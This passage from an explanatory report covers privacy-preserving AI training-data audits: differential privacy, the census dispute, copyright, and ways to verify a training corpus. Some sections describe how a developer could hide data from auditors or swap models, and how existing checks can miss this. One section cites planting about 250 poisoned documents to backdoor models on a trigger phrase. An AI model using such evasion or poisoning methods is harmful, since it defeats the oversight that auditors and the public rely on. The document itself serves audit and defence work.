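6. Report any count from one to nine as "one to nine", and round larger counts to the nearest ten so that nobody can recover a small count by subtraction.
7. Record every step in a log, and return only the counts.

Software reads all 4,000 documents here, so the auditor doesn't have to start with a sample of 117. Suppose 100 of the documents are real patient records. If the classifier flags 80 of those and wrongly flags 78 of the other 3,900, the locked folder will hold 158 flagged documents and the 100 random ones.

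The medical records specialist would still have to read those 258 documents in the supervised room, because a classifier can't reliably tell a real letter from a good imitation. The random documents would help show whether the classifier had missed hundreds of real records. They would probably not include any of the 20 it missed in this example, since a random 100 would contain at least one of them only about 40 per cent of the time.

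## What can differential privacy release, and what does it hide?

The remote query in the running case rounds its counts to the nearest ten to hide whether any one letter was in the corpus. Rounding makes this harder to find out, but not impossible. A true count of 4,004 is reported as 4,000, and one more document would change the reported count to 4,010. An outsider who already knew about 4,004 of the documents could tell whether the corpus also held the one they cared about.

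Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a released result can depend on any one record or contributor, and it holds whatever the outsider already knows. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues) describes it as the chief technical tool for "output privacy", which means that someone who receives a result can't work out the underlying data from it. The usual method is to add random noise, but this hides small numbers, which may matter most in the clinical notes audit.

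### The definition

Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced the idea in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006). Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them lacks a single unit, such as one document. A program M that answers questions about the data is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

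P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

where the probabilities come from the program's own random choices. The inequality also has to hold with D and D′ swapped, so one document can't make any result much more likely or much less likely.

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one document can change the probability of a result. At ε = 0.1, a document can make a result at most 1.11 times as likely. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and at ε = 10 it is about 22,000. Suppose an insurer thinks there is an even chance that a patient's letter is in the corpus. A result released at ε = 0.1 can raise the insurer's estimate to 52 per cent at most. At ε = 1 the maximum is 73 per cent, and at ε = 10 it is above 99.99 per cent.

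Differential privacy doesn't stop anyone from learning general facts. If an audit finds that thousands of letters leaked from one hospital, people will suspect that any given patient's letter is among them, whether or not it is. The guarantee also covers only the released result. If the developer trained the model without differential privacy, someone may still be able to extract training passages from it, however much noise the audit adds to its counts.

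### Noise on a single count

To protect a count, the data holder first works out how far one unit could change it. This is the sensitivity, written Δ. If the unit is a document, adding or removing one changes the number of documents on which the "clinical notes" feature fires by at most 1, so Δ = 1. The holder then adds a random number z drawn from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away equally on both sides:

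density of z = (1/2b) × e^(−|z|/b)

The scale b sets how spread out the noise is. Suppose the true count is c with the letter and c′ without it. The chance of publishing a particular number r depends on how far r is from the true count, so the ratio of the two chances is

e^((|r − c′| − |r − c|)/b) ≤ e^(|c − c′|/b) ≤ e^(Δ/b)

The middle step holds because changing the true count by some amount changes its distance from r by at most that amount. Setting b = Δ/ε makes the last term e^ε, as the definition requires.

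Laplace noise with scale b exceeds t in size with probability e^(−t/b), which falls to 5 per cent when t is about 3b. At ε = 0.1, with the document as the unit of privacy, b is 10 and the 95 per cent error is about 30. A count of 4,000 would usually come out between 3,970 and 4,030, which is accurate enough for the audit. A count of 40 would usually come out between 10 and 70, so a reader could be fairly sure that the true count wasn't zero but would learn little else.

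The noise would hide a leak of three letters, and no other differentially private method could reliably reveal it. If a test for one patient's letter gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when the letter is absent, the definition of differential privacy at ε = 0.1 means the test can detect the letter at most 5.5 per cent of the time when it is present. An absence check depends on whether particular letters are present, which is what differential privacy hides, so the auditor should give small counts to a regulator or the hospital in confidence and add noise only to the public version.

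Someone also has to generate the noise. If the developer does it privately, it could lower an embarrassing count by 30 and attribute the difference to chance. If the auditor does it, the auditor can subtract the noise and recover the exact count. A third party could generate the random numbers and keep them secret, with a regulator able to inspect them later.

### Whose privacy?

The calculation so far protects one document, which may not protect one person. The guarantee means little until someone chooses the privacy unit, which is what the definition counts as "one". The US government's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) treats the unit as part of the guarantee, alongside ε. If 12 letters in the corpus are about the same patient, a guarantee of ε = 0.1 per document weakens to ε = 1.2 for that patient, and the factor rises from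 1.11 to 3.3.

Protecting a whole contributor requires far more noise than protecting a single document. Suppose a publisher, hospital or website may own up to 1,000 of the documents on which the feature fires. Removing one contributor could then change the count by 1,000, so at ε = 0.1 the noise scale is 10,000 and the 95 per cent error is about 30,000. The reported count might be minus 12,000, and a true count of 4,000 or 40 could not be reliably distinguished from zero.

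The holder could reduce the noise by counting at most ten documents from each contributor, which lowers the scale to 100 and the error to 300. But if 3,000 of the documents came from three textbook publishers, they would count as only 30. It may be better to ask how many contributors supplied at least one such document. Each contributor then changes the answer by at most 1, so the scale returns to 10. The auditor would learn whether the clinical text came from thousands of sources or a few, but could not tell three sources from none.

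Any privacy unit larger than a document is hard to apply to web text. A hospital letter may concern a patient, a doctor and the patient's relatives, and copies may appear on several websites. A developer can't limit how many documents each person contributes unless it knows which documents concern the same person, and finding out would involve the close reading that the noise is supposed to make unnecessary. The audit could use the document or the web domain as the unit and state that a patient with many letters gets weaker protection.

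### What many questions cost

Each answer weakens the privacy guarantee. If two results have limits of ε₁ and ε₂, including a document can make the pair at most e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁+ε₂) times as likely, so the values of ε add up. Because of this rule, called composition, somebody has to set a total budget for ε and record how much each answer uses.

Suppose the developer has an autoencoder with 100,000 features and wants to publish a count for each, with a total ε of 1. Splitting ε equally gives each count an ε of 0.00001, so the noise scale is 100,000 and 95 per cent of errors fall within about 300,000 in either direction. Almost every count would be useless. The calculation must allow for the possibility that a single document activates all 100,000 features.

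If the system instead counts each document towards only its 100 strongest features, removing a document changes all the counts by at most 100 in total. The noise scale falls from 100,000 to 100, and the "clinical notes" count becomes 4,000 give or take 300. However, the count can miss some relevant documents. A long textbook chapter with two specimen notes, for example, may have 100 features stronger than "clinical notes" and so be left out. The system should choose each document's features using only that document's scores. If the choice depended on other documents, removing one could change the counts by more than 100.

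A slightly weaker definition allows smaller errors when there are many counts. It adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the inequality, so the guarantee can fail with roughly that probability. The holder can then use Gaussian (normally distributed) noise, which grows with the square root of the number of counts a document can affect. The table gives approximate 95 per cent errors for one count when the total ε is 1.

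| Counts released | Laplace noise | Gaussian noise, δ = one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 features, no cap | 300,000 | 4,600 |
| 100,000 features, at most 100 per document | 300 | 150 |
| 6 features | 18 | 36 |

These errors apply to one count at a time, and a reader who scans 100,000 counts for something interesting will find flukes. With capped Laplace noise, about 46 features that never fire would still show counts above 700. An auditor should choose which features to examine before seeing the noisy list, or treat a surprising count as a reason to investigate inside the secure setting.

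Some questions use little of the privacy budget. The remote query sorts each document as a patient record, textbook, fiction or unclear. Since each document falls into only one group, removing it changes only one of the four counts, so releasing all four uses no more of the budget than releasing one. At ε = 0.1, a count of 100 patient records would typically be reported as a number between 70 and 130. A breakdown into 50 kinds of source would also use no more of the budget, provided each document had a single source.

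Noise also limits the subtraction problem that human output checkers face. Someone who holds a patient's letter could compare counts at thresholds just below and just above the letter's feature score. If both counts carry noise at ε = 0.1, the comparison can change the odds that the letter is in the corpus by a factor of at most 1.22. Asking the same question 100 times and averaging the answers would cancel much of the noise but use a privacy budget of 10, so the system should return the same stored answer each time.

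Once the first auditor has used up the privacy budget, a second auditor can reuse the published answers but can't get new ones to check them. A developer could also use up the budget on trivial questions before the audit begins. The audit agreement should therefore reserve some of the budget for later auditors, and access to exact figures inside the secure setting shouldn't depend on how much budget is left.

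### Large groups stay visible

The guarantee is weaker for larger groups of documents. If one document can change the odds by a factor of up to e^ε, a group of k documents can change them by a factor of up to e^(kε). For k = 250 and ε = 0.1, that factor is e²⁵, or about 72 billion, which offers effectively no protection.

This is often an advantage for an auditor. The 2025 poisoning study found that about 250 planted documents were enough to make models of several sizes misbehave on a trigger phrase. If an auditor knew the phrase or had a feature that responded to it, a noisy count at ε = 0.1 would be 250, give or take 30. Noise alone would produce a count above 125 about twice in a million attempts. The planted set would be obvious, although nobody could tell from the count whether any single document belonged to it. An auditor with neither the phrase nor such a feature would not know what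 to count and would gain nothing.

Whether differential privacy also protects a poisoner depends on the choice of unit. If the unit is a contributor with up to 1,000 documents, the noise would protect an attacker who planted all 250 poisoned documents from one website as well as it protects a hospital.

### Why a quotation can't be private

Top-activating examples are the usual evidence for a feature's label. Suppose the strongest one for "clinical notes" is a sentence that occurs in just one letter. With the letter in the corpus, the program quotes that sentence with some probability p. Without it, the program can't quote the sentence at all, so the probability is zero. The definition then requires

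p ≤ e^ε × 0 = 0

No value of ε, however large, allows the program to quote the sentence. Under the weaker definition, p can be as high as δ, so a program satisfying it could quote the sentence about once in a trillion runs. Replacing the patient's name makes no difference if the altered sentence could still only have come from that letter. The definition also makes no exception for harmless text, so it would rule out quoting a line from a drama script that anyone can read online.

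Differential privacy can release phrases that many patients' notes share, because no single note determines whether they appear. The system could count the patients behind each phrase, add noise, and publish the phrase only if the result passes a threshold. If each patient counts towards one phrase and δ is one in a trillion, the threshold is about 270 patients at ε = 0.1 and about 28 at ε = 1. "Discharged home in stable condition" would probably pass, but it would do little to show whether the letters were real.

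A better substitute is to use the private documents to select among public ones. The auditor collects 1,000 passages that are safe to print, including textbook extracts, scenes from scripts and invented patient notes. The program matches each document on which the feature fires to the passage it most resembles, then publishes the passages with a noisy count of their matches. Each document adds to only one count, so at ε = 0.1 each count has an error of about 30. If textbook extracts had 3,000 matches, scripts 900 and invented notes 100, a reader would see all three kinds. Publishing only the top result would hide the 100 documents that might be real patient records.

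The public passages limit what the votes can reveal. A private letter in Portuguese still counts as a vote for one of the passages, even if they are all in English. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a language model to write the candidate passages, has it write variations on those with the most votes after noise is added, and repeats the process. The candidates become more like the private text over several rounds, but each round uses some of the privacy budget.

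The developer could instead train a generator on the 4,000 documents with a private training method, which limits each document's effect on every update and adds noise to the updates. The generator's output would then carry a privacy guarantee that ordinary synthetic records lack. But with only 4,000 documents, the noise could obscure much of what the generator would otherwise learn, and it would obscure the 100 real records first. As with invented letters, the auditor should report the feature scores of any substitutes, since a plausible synthetic note may not activate the feature. Even one that does cannot show that a real patient's letter was in the corpus.

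### Summaries with a minimum size

Anthropic takes a less formal approach with Clio, a system for studying how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. A model extracts the main points of each conversation, with instructions to leave out identifying details. Software groups similar conversations, and a model writes a title and short summary for each group. Clio drops small groups, and a final model checks the remaining summaries. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum group size and describes the final check as a score from 1 to 5.

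*Clio* (2024) reports that private information in the summaries fell to undetectable levels in Anthropic's test on 5,000 conversations. The test relied on a model's privacy scores, so it could detect only the private information that model recognised. Clio is not differentially private, and the paper explains that formal guarantees are hard to apply to rich text descriptions.

The minimum size shows why, because a group of 50 conversations produces a summary and a group of 49 does not. Adding one conversation can therefore raise the chance of seeing that summary from zero to near certainty. Someone who could add 49 similar conversations might use them to bring the group containing a target's conversation up to the minimum. A person could try the same thing with training data by posting web pages, but they would have to post them before the developer's crawl, and the attack would be much slower.

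*Urania* (2025) describes a version with a differential privacy guarantee. It groups conversations with a private clustering method, picks keywords using noisy counts, and has a model write each summary from the keywords alone. Because the keywords are already protected, writing the summaries uses no more of the privacy budget. The summaries lose detail, however, and one built from "discharge", "metoprolol" and "follow-up" can't show whether the text came from a textbook or a leaked medical record.

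For the clinical notes, Clio-style summaries would help an auditor see roughly what kinds of document activate the feature, and people could check a few dozen summaries before release. But a minimum group size of 50 would hide a small leak, so smaller groups should go to the medical records specialist instead of being dropped.

### The 2020 census

The US Census Bureau's use of differential privacy for the 2020 census is the largest precedent, and it is still disputed. Desfontaines recounts in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that from 1990 to 2010 the Bureau protected census tables mainly by swapping details between records. Bureau staff then attacked their own 2010 tables, using the published totals to reconstruct a record of census block, sex, age, race and ethnicity for each of 308.7 million people. Of these reconstructions, 46 per cent matched the confidential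 record exactly. By linking the reconstructions to commercial databases, staff correctly identified about 52 million people.

For the data that states use to draw voting districts, the Bureau set a total ε of 19.61 (17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing), using the weaker definition with δ. Taken literally, an ε of 19.61 lets one person's record make a result about 330 million times as likely. Desfontaines, who supports the method, says the Bureau chose its settings to keep the data as useful as possible at an acceptable level of protection, not to give a rock-solid guarantee. The Bureau added no noise to state population totals, which determine each state's number of seats in the House of Representatives.

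The errors were small for large places. In tests on 2010 data, the published population of a county was off by about two people on average. Data for individual blocks were less reliable, and the Bureau warned that some blocks would appear to have occupied homes with no residents, or children living without adults. It advised people to combine blocks so that the errors would partly cancel. *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection Methods* (Kenny, McCartan and colleagues, 2024) found that the new method was about as accurate as swapping. Errors from both were generally no larger than the census's other errors, but they could be substantial for places with few people.

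Some of the trouble arose because the Bureau adjusted its noisy counts so that none were negative and the tables added up. This tends to push very small counts up and others down. An audit could avoid this by publishing the unadjusted noisy counts, including any negative ones, with their error ranges.

Demographers objected to the method and to the Bureau's reason for using it. In 2021, Kenny and colleagues tested an earlier version, with a privacy budget of 12.2, and warned that the data could not support districts of equal population by the usual standard. The Bureau then raised the budget. Ruggles and Van Riper, in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022), argued that the Bureau's reconstruction attack had no control group. They simulated random guessing and concluded that chance would produce most of the reported matches. Ruggles has since called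 the claimed threat "laughably exaggerated" and says the Bureau added so little noise that the 2020 data were virtually unaffected, according to The Center Square's *Census Bureau plans 2030 count as 2020 lawsuit continues* (2026).

The Bureau's researchers replied in *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023). They showed that, for 70 per cent of blocks, an attacker could confirm from published tables alone that every record had been reconstructed perfectly. In those blocks, the attacker could infer with 95 per cent accuracy the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million people who differed from most of their neighbours. Guessing does badly on those people, so this result is a much better answer to the objection about chance than the original 46 per cent figure. It doesn't settle how much harm would follow if somebody learned a neighbour's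 census answers, which is partly a question of values.

Legal challenges to the method have so far failed. Alabama sued in 2021 and later dropped the case. In 2025 America First Legal, a conservative law group, sued over both differential privacy and imputation, which is how the Bureau estimates the people it failed to reach. On February 3, 2026, a court dismissed the case as filed too late, according to Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*, and it dismissed an amended version in July. Pedroso's *NRF-Supported Voters Call on SCOTUS to Reject Conservative Legal Effort* (2026) reports that the appeal was before the Supreme Court in mid-October. The appeal no longer concerns the noise that differential privacy adds. The Department of Justice's *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm* addresses only whether the challengers have standing to contest imputation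 and whether they sued in time.

Opponents of noise won more from the Department of Commerce than from the courts. In June 2026, the department banned noise, but only in new statistics from the Census Bureau and BEA. The ban leaves the 2020 data in place and doesn't bind AI developers or auditors. The department says noise undermined confidence in its statistics. It now prefers to publish less detailed tables, with suppression as a last resort.

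*How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) reports that the Bureau reads the ban as also covering swapping and most synthetic data, but as still allowing random subsampling and rounding up or down at random. The last redistricting file without noise dates from 1980 and had much less detail. John Abowd, the former chief scientist who led the change for 2020, told NPR that he expects most mapmakers to find such data unusable (*A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, Michigan Public, 2026). The Bureau says it plans to publish a trial version of its 2030 methods in mid-2027. A new administration could revoke the order before the 2030 census.

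The census had a decade of preparation, a fixed questionnaire and a federal law requiring confidentiality, and its privacy budget still ended up at 19.61 after users complained. An AI developer and an auditor would have none of those advantages. They should first try several budgets on a public corpus, so the report's intended users can see which findings are still usable after noise is added.

### Could a privacy guarantee protect copyright?

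Differential privacy limits the influence of any one document, and copying a book is an extreme kind of influence. It is tempting to conclude that a private release can't infringe copyright. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, developed a related guarantee for the text that a model writes. They compare the model with a "safe" one that never had access to a given work C. The model meets their standard, which they call near access-freeness, if for every prompt x and every possible answer y

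P(y | x) ≤ 2^k × P_safe(y | x)

for some small k. US copyright law normally requires proof that the defendant had access to the work as well as produced something similar. If a model that never saw the work would be almost as likely to write the same passage, they argue, access made little difference.

They also give a way to build such a model. The developer splits the training data in two, so that each copyrighted work is in only one half, and trains a model on each half. The combined model gives each answer a probability proportional to the lower of the two models' probabilities for it. Suppose one half contains the script of a hospital drama, and the model trained on it reproduces a scene one time in ten. The other model was not trained on the script and would write the same scene with a probability of, say, 10⁻⁵⁰. If the lower probabilities for all possible answers add up to one half,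 each is doubled to make the total 1, so the combined model reproduces the scene with a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁵⁰. This guarantee is weaker than differential privacy because it limits what the model writes but not what its weights contain.

*Can Copyright Be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen, Livni and Moran, 2023) argues against equating copyright with privacy. Copyright leaves ideas, facts and styles free to use, partly to encourage people to build on earlier work. A rule against being influenced by a medical textbook would restrict use of its medical knowledge as well as its wording. The law also permits some copying, such as fair use and quotation from works whose copyright has expired. In these respects, a mathematical privacy rule is too strict a test for copyright.

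Near access-freeness can also be too lax. A famous passage may appear in reviews, fan sites and study guides, so a "safe" model trained without one document can still learn the passage from the others. Splitting the data fails for the same reason. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) shows that a model can satisfy near access-freeness and still let users extract a work word for word. The paper also proves that differential privacy gives a form of protection against copying if the developer first removes duplicates, so that each protected work affects only one unit of the data. This is hard to do for a web corpus, because the developer would have to find paraphrases and adaptations as well as exact copies.

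Critics have the stronger argument against using differential privacy to define copyright infringement. A differentially private release can still make verbatim copying very unlikely if the guarantee covers the right unit. If an auditor publishes synthetic notes with a guarantee for each document, and the developer split a textbook into 600 single-page documents, including the textbook could change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e^(600ε). That bound is too loose to be useful even at ε = 0.1. A guarantee for each rightsholder would be meaningful, but the noise it requires might leave nothing worth publishing.

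For an audit report, copyright usually calls for less protection than privacy does. Quoting two lines of a textbook violates differential privacy at any ε but may be lawful. Adding noise to a count doesn't make it lawful to have copied a work illegally to compute that count. The auditor could therefore add noise only to protect patients, and protect publishers by keeping quotations short and limiting how much it quotes from each book. Document-level noise wouldn't hide a publisher's licensing terms either, since it would leave a count of 3,000 licensed textbook pages almost unchanged.

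## How can the auditor know that the data shown is the data used?

Every safeguard so far depends on the developer giving access to the real training corpus. Suppose the developer first deletes the 100 real patient records and shows the auditor only the other 3,900 "clinical notes" documents. The remote query would run as agreed, the output checkers would approve counts that were accurate for the documents shown, and the auditor would wrongly report that the model had learned from textbooks and fiction rather than patient records.

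In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) note that evaluators may need assurance that the information they receive is accurate, as well as access to it. They also warn that a developer could let evaluators test one version of a model and sell another. Auditors of training data face both problems, because the corpus they are shown may not be the one that trained the model, and the model they test may not be the one the public uses.

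A court can punish a litigant who hides evidence, and the publishers want it to punish OpenAI for allegedly staying silent about its search tools. An auditor in a voluntary audit has no such power, so it needs evidence that doesn't rest on the developer's word. Some kinds of evidence require almost no resources but would miss most deceptions. Others would catch a single altered document but require too many resources for a large model.

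### Testing the finished model

The cheapest check needs only the finished model and a text that somebody suspects was in the corpus. Researchers call it membership inference. A simple version compares the model's loss (its prediction error) on the text d with its average loss on similar texts that it can't have seen:

score(d) = average loss on unseen texts − loss on d

A high score means the model predicts d unusually well, perhaps because it trained on d. If a hospital's letter scored highly but was missing from the corpus the developer showed, the auditor would have reason to ask whether that corpus was complete.

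It would not be much more than that, because a good guess can look like memorisation, as with text recovered from a model, and the model may have trained on a near copy. The unseen texts also have to be comparable to the suspect ones. If the suspect letters date from 2019 and the others from 2026, the test may only detect a change in which drugs doctors prescribe.

The effect of training on one text also fades as training continues. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, measured such scores throughout the training of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. On average, the score for a batch of text peaked just after the model had trained on it, then gradually fell. An auditor who has only the finished model therefore misses much of the signal.

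False alarms are a serious problem when few of the suspect texts were in the corpus. Suppose a hospital tests 1,000 letters, of which 10 were used, and the test catches 20 per cent of used letters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It would flag about 12 letters, only 2 of which were used. Testing a whole collection at once works better if the developer used most of it, because the weak signals from many texts add up.

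Planting a marker in advance gives much stronger evidence. The hospital could pick one string at random from a million possible strings and hide it in its web pages. If a later model assigns that string a higher probability than any of the other 999,999, the chance of that happening without training on the pages is one in a million. But a model may not memorise a string that appears only once in its training data, and the method doesn't work for letters that have already leaked.

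### Fixing the dataset in advance

A commitment lets the developer lock in the contents of its corpus without showing them to anyone. It relies on a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, whereas PhotoDNA's image hashes are designed to be less sensitive to small changes. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 string.

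One hash of the entire corpus would fix its contents, but the auditor would need the entire corpus to check it. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. Take a corpus of four documents, where H is the hash function:

h₁ = H(textbook page), h₂ = H(patient letter), h₃ = H(drama script), h₄ = H(forum post)

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)

root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

The developer publishes only the root. To prove later that the patient letter was in the corpus, it shows the auditor the letter, h₁ and h₃₄. The auditor hashes the letter to get h₂, combines it with h₁ to get h₁₂, combines that with h₃₄, and checks that the result equals the published root. The auditor never sees the other three documents. A tree for 10 billion documents has 34 levels, so each proof needs 34 hashes, or about one kilobyte.

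The developer should add a secret random number to each document before hashing it. Otherwise someone who received h₁ as part of a proof could guess the neighbouring document's text, hash the guess and compare the result with h₁. Each hash should also cover the document's web address, collection date and source, so that the developer can't later relabel a page from a web crawl as part of a publisher's licensed files.

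The developer has to publish the root before training starts, or add to it as training proceeds, and lodge it with someone who will record the date. If it waits until the auditor asks for access, it can compute the root from the cleaned copy. If it publishes early, it doesn't yet know which documents an auditor will ask about, and if it later deletes the 100 patient records, it can't rebuild the published root from the copy that remains. When the law requires it to erase a record, it can keep the record's hash so that the rest of the tree still works, and the auditor will see that something is missing.

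A root shows that the developer had certain documents on a certain date, but not that it trained on them, or only on them. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) adds a ledger that links the data to the model. After each training step, or at chosen checkpoints, the developer records which documents it used and a commitment to the updated weights. A chain of hashes connects the entries, so changing an early entry would change everything after it. The auditor recomputes the root, follows the chain, matches the first and last weights, and checks that the recorded results are consistent. The tree is built from document IDs, so unless each ID is a hash of the document's text, the developer could change the text it refers to without changing the root.

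A developer could still write a false ledger from the start by listing only the clean documents but also training on the patient letters. To detect that, someone has to repeat some of the training.

### Replaying parts of the training

Choi and colleagues call a method for this a "Proof-of-Training-Data", meaning any procedure by which a developer can convince an auditor of which data produced a set of weights. The developer hands over a transcript of the training, which includes the data, the code, the settings and copies of the weights saved along the way, called checkpoints. The auditor picks two neighbouring checkpoints, W₀ and W₁, trains from W₀ on the data that the developer says it used between them, and gets new weights Ŵ. The auditor then computes

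error = ‖Ŵ − W₁‖ / ½(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖)

which is the gap between the replayed and reported weights, divided by how far the weights moved during that segment. The error is rarely zero even for an honest developer, because computer hardware introduces small random differences. The auditor has to allow some tolerance.

A dishonest developer might invent a second transcript that uses clean data and ends at the same weights. The developer could start from weights close to the final ones, or craft documents that push the weights toward them. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues compute a random seed from the hashes of all the documents and use it to set both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one letter in one document then produces an unrelated order, which won't match the saved checkpoints. The auditor can test the match with little computation by using the memorisation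 scores described above, since each batch should score highest at the checkpoint that follows it. Checking 1 per cent of the data this way takes about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original training.

In experiments with GPT-2, these tests caught developers who joined two separate training runs, made up checkpoints by averaging others, or skipped some of the data they claimed to have used. The tests are weakest at detecting undisclosed extra data, such as 100 hidden patient letters, because the auditor can't compute a score for documents nobody has mentioned and can only find them by replaying the right segment. Choi and colleagues say their method would miss a modest amount of text added to a few segments, and so can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors.

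Suppose a developer divides its training on 10 billion documents into 10,000 segments of a million documents each. If it altered 1 per cent of the segments, replaying 300 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one altered segment, as in the spot check of feature scores. The table compares this case with a developer that planned ahead, declared a corpus without the 4,000 clinical documents, and trained on them anyway.

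| What the developer did | Chance that 300 replays include an altered segment | Would an approximate replay notice? | Would an exact replay notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made large changes to 1 per cent of segments | 95% | Yes | Yes |
| Added one hidden document to each of 4,000 segments | Almost 100% | Almost certainly not | Yes |
| Added all 4,000 to one segment | 3% | Doubtful | Yes |

The effect of one document in a million would be indistinguishable from hardware noise. Even if all 4,000 were in one segment, they would make up only 0.4 per cent of it, and the smallest addition in the main GPT-2 experiment was 5 per cent. So the auditor would probably miss the 4,000 documents however the developer arranged them.

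The replays are also expensive. Running 300 of the 10,000 segments takes 3 per cent of the training compute, or $3 million for a model that cost $100 million to train. If the model has 100 billion parameters and each needs 12 bytes of saved state, 10,000 checkpoints take up 12 petabytes. The auditor also needs hardware that can train the model. The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its own training data.

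Replay also does not solve the confidentiality problem, because the auditor receives the data, the weights and the code. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) noted that commercial concerns might make developers reluctant to reveal such transcripts. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which applies sealed records and selective replay to fine-tuning, still discloses the checkpoints and batches that each replay needs.

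### Getting exactly the same answer

An exact replay of training would reveal even one hidden document. But ordinary training can't be repeated exactly, because computers round numbers and the result depends on the order in which they add them. A machine that keeps three digits calculates (1,000 + 4) + 4 as 1,000, because it rounds 1,004 down twice. It calculates 1,000 + (4 + 4) as 1,010. Graphics processors split long sums into thousands of pieces, and different processor models combine the pieces in different orders.

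The company Gensyn removed these differences by fixing the order of every sum, the rounding rules, the random numbers and the sequence of documents. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting model, which has 1.6 billion parameters. Anyone can rerun one of its training steps on an ordinary computer and get the same result to the last bit. Gensyn also published the data, a hash for every step, and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Since nobody could afford to replay all of the roughly 85,000 steps alone, the company wants many volunteers to check a few each.

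This made training about five times as expensive as an optimised version would have been. It also doesn't remove the sampling problem. At 1,000 tokens each, the 4,000 documents would fit into a single step of OPEN-1B's training, and 300 random checks would have about a 0.4 per cent chance of picking that step. Volunteers can check every step because the data is public, but a developer with a confidential corpus can't give them access to it.

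*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that checks training as it happens. The software takes a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update, chains the records together with hashes, and immediately replays a random 1 per cent of updates. On models with up to 2 billion parameters, it slowed training by at most 19 per cent. When enough text was inserted, removed or swapped to poison a model, the software detected the change with near certainty. But the experiments spread the altered text evenly over the run. If a developer put all its altered text into one update, there would be only about a 1 per cent chance of that update being replayed.

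The fast version also runs a scrambled program on the developer's own computers and assumes that the developer can't forge or modify it. That assumption is reasonable for researchers competing on a public leaderboard, the use Liu and Sharma have in mind. It is less safe for a company hiding a patient data leak, which has more money and a stronger motive to tamper with the program.

Evidence from outside the developer's software would be harder to fake. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes devices that record traffic on a data center's network. The developer keeps the recordings, and an inspector receives only signed hashes of them. The inspector can later pick random portions of the recordings and require the developer to open them in a secure environment. The recordings might reveal training that the developer left out of its ledger.

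### Proving it without showing anything

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. The developer could use one to prove that it knows a dataset with the published root, and that running the specified training program on that dataset gives weights with the published hash. The developer turns the whole calculation into a huge system of equations and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them. The auditor checks a short proof without seeing any documents or weights. The proof covers every step, so the developer can't hide 100 letters in a segment that the auditor didn't sample.

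Liu and Sharma describe existing methods of producing the proof as usually too slow to be practical, and cite one that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters, one update of a model with 100 billion would take nearly three hours, and 100,000 updates would take more than 30 years on similar hardware. Splitting the work across many machines would reduce the time, but larger batches of text would increase it. Not everyone thinks the obstacle is permanent, as Liu and Sharma also list a June 2026 paper by Peigné, Nguyen and Wang titled *Zero Knowledge Verification for Frontier AI Training Is Possible*.

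Smaller claims take less work to prove. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) leaves out the training history, so the work doesn't depend on how long training took. The developer commits to the finished model, the auditor then chooses some test passages, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. This would stop a developer from swapping in a different model for the test, but inferring from a low loss that a patient's letter was in the training data is still only membership inference, with the same false alarms.

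*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes other protocols that certify statistical properties of a dataset without revealing any examples. A developer might prove that 0.5 per cent of its documents are medical. For the clinical notes, it would be more useful to prove that an agreed classifier put 3,000 of the committed documents in the textbook group and 100 in the patient group.

### What a secure enclave can prove

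A secure enclave isolates the code it runs and encrypts its memory, so that even the computer's owner should not be able to look inside. It can also prove which program it ran, through a process called attestation. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains the steps.

The manufacturer builds a secret into each chip, from which the chip derives a signing key, and publishes a certificate for that key. As the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of software that loads. The outsider sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs a report containing the hashes and that number, which shows that the report is new. The outsider compares the hashes with those of the software both sides agreed on, which works best if anyone can rebuild that software from its source code and get identical hashes. If everything matches, the outsider sends confidential data over an encrypted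 connection that only that enclave can read.

In 2024 Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute and OpenMined ran the first trial to involve an AI company. They tested GPT-2 in place of a Claude model and used five rows from a public biology dataset in place of secret questions. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the whole process took 28 minutes. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds. People spent the rest of the time proposing, reviewing and approving the code, even though everyone was on the same call.

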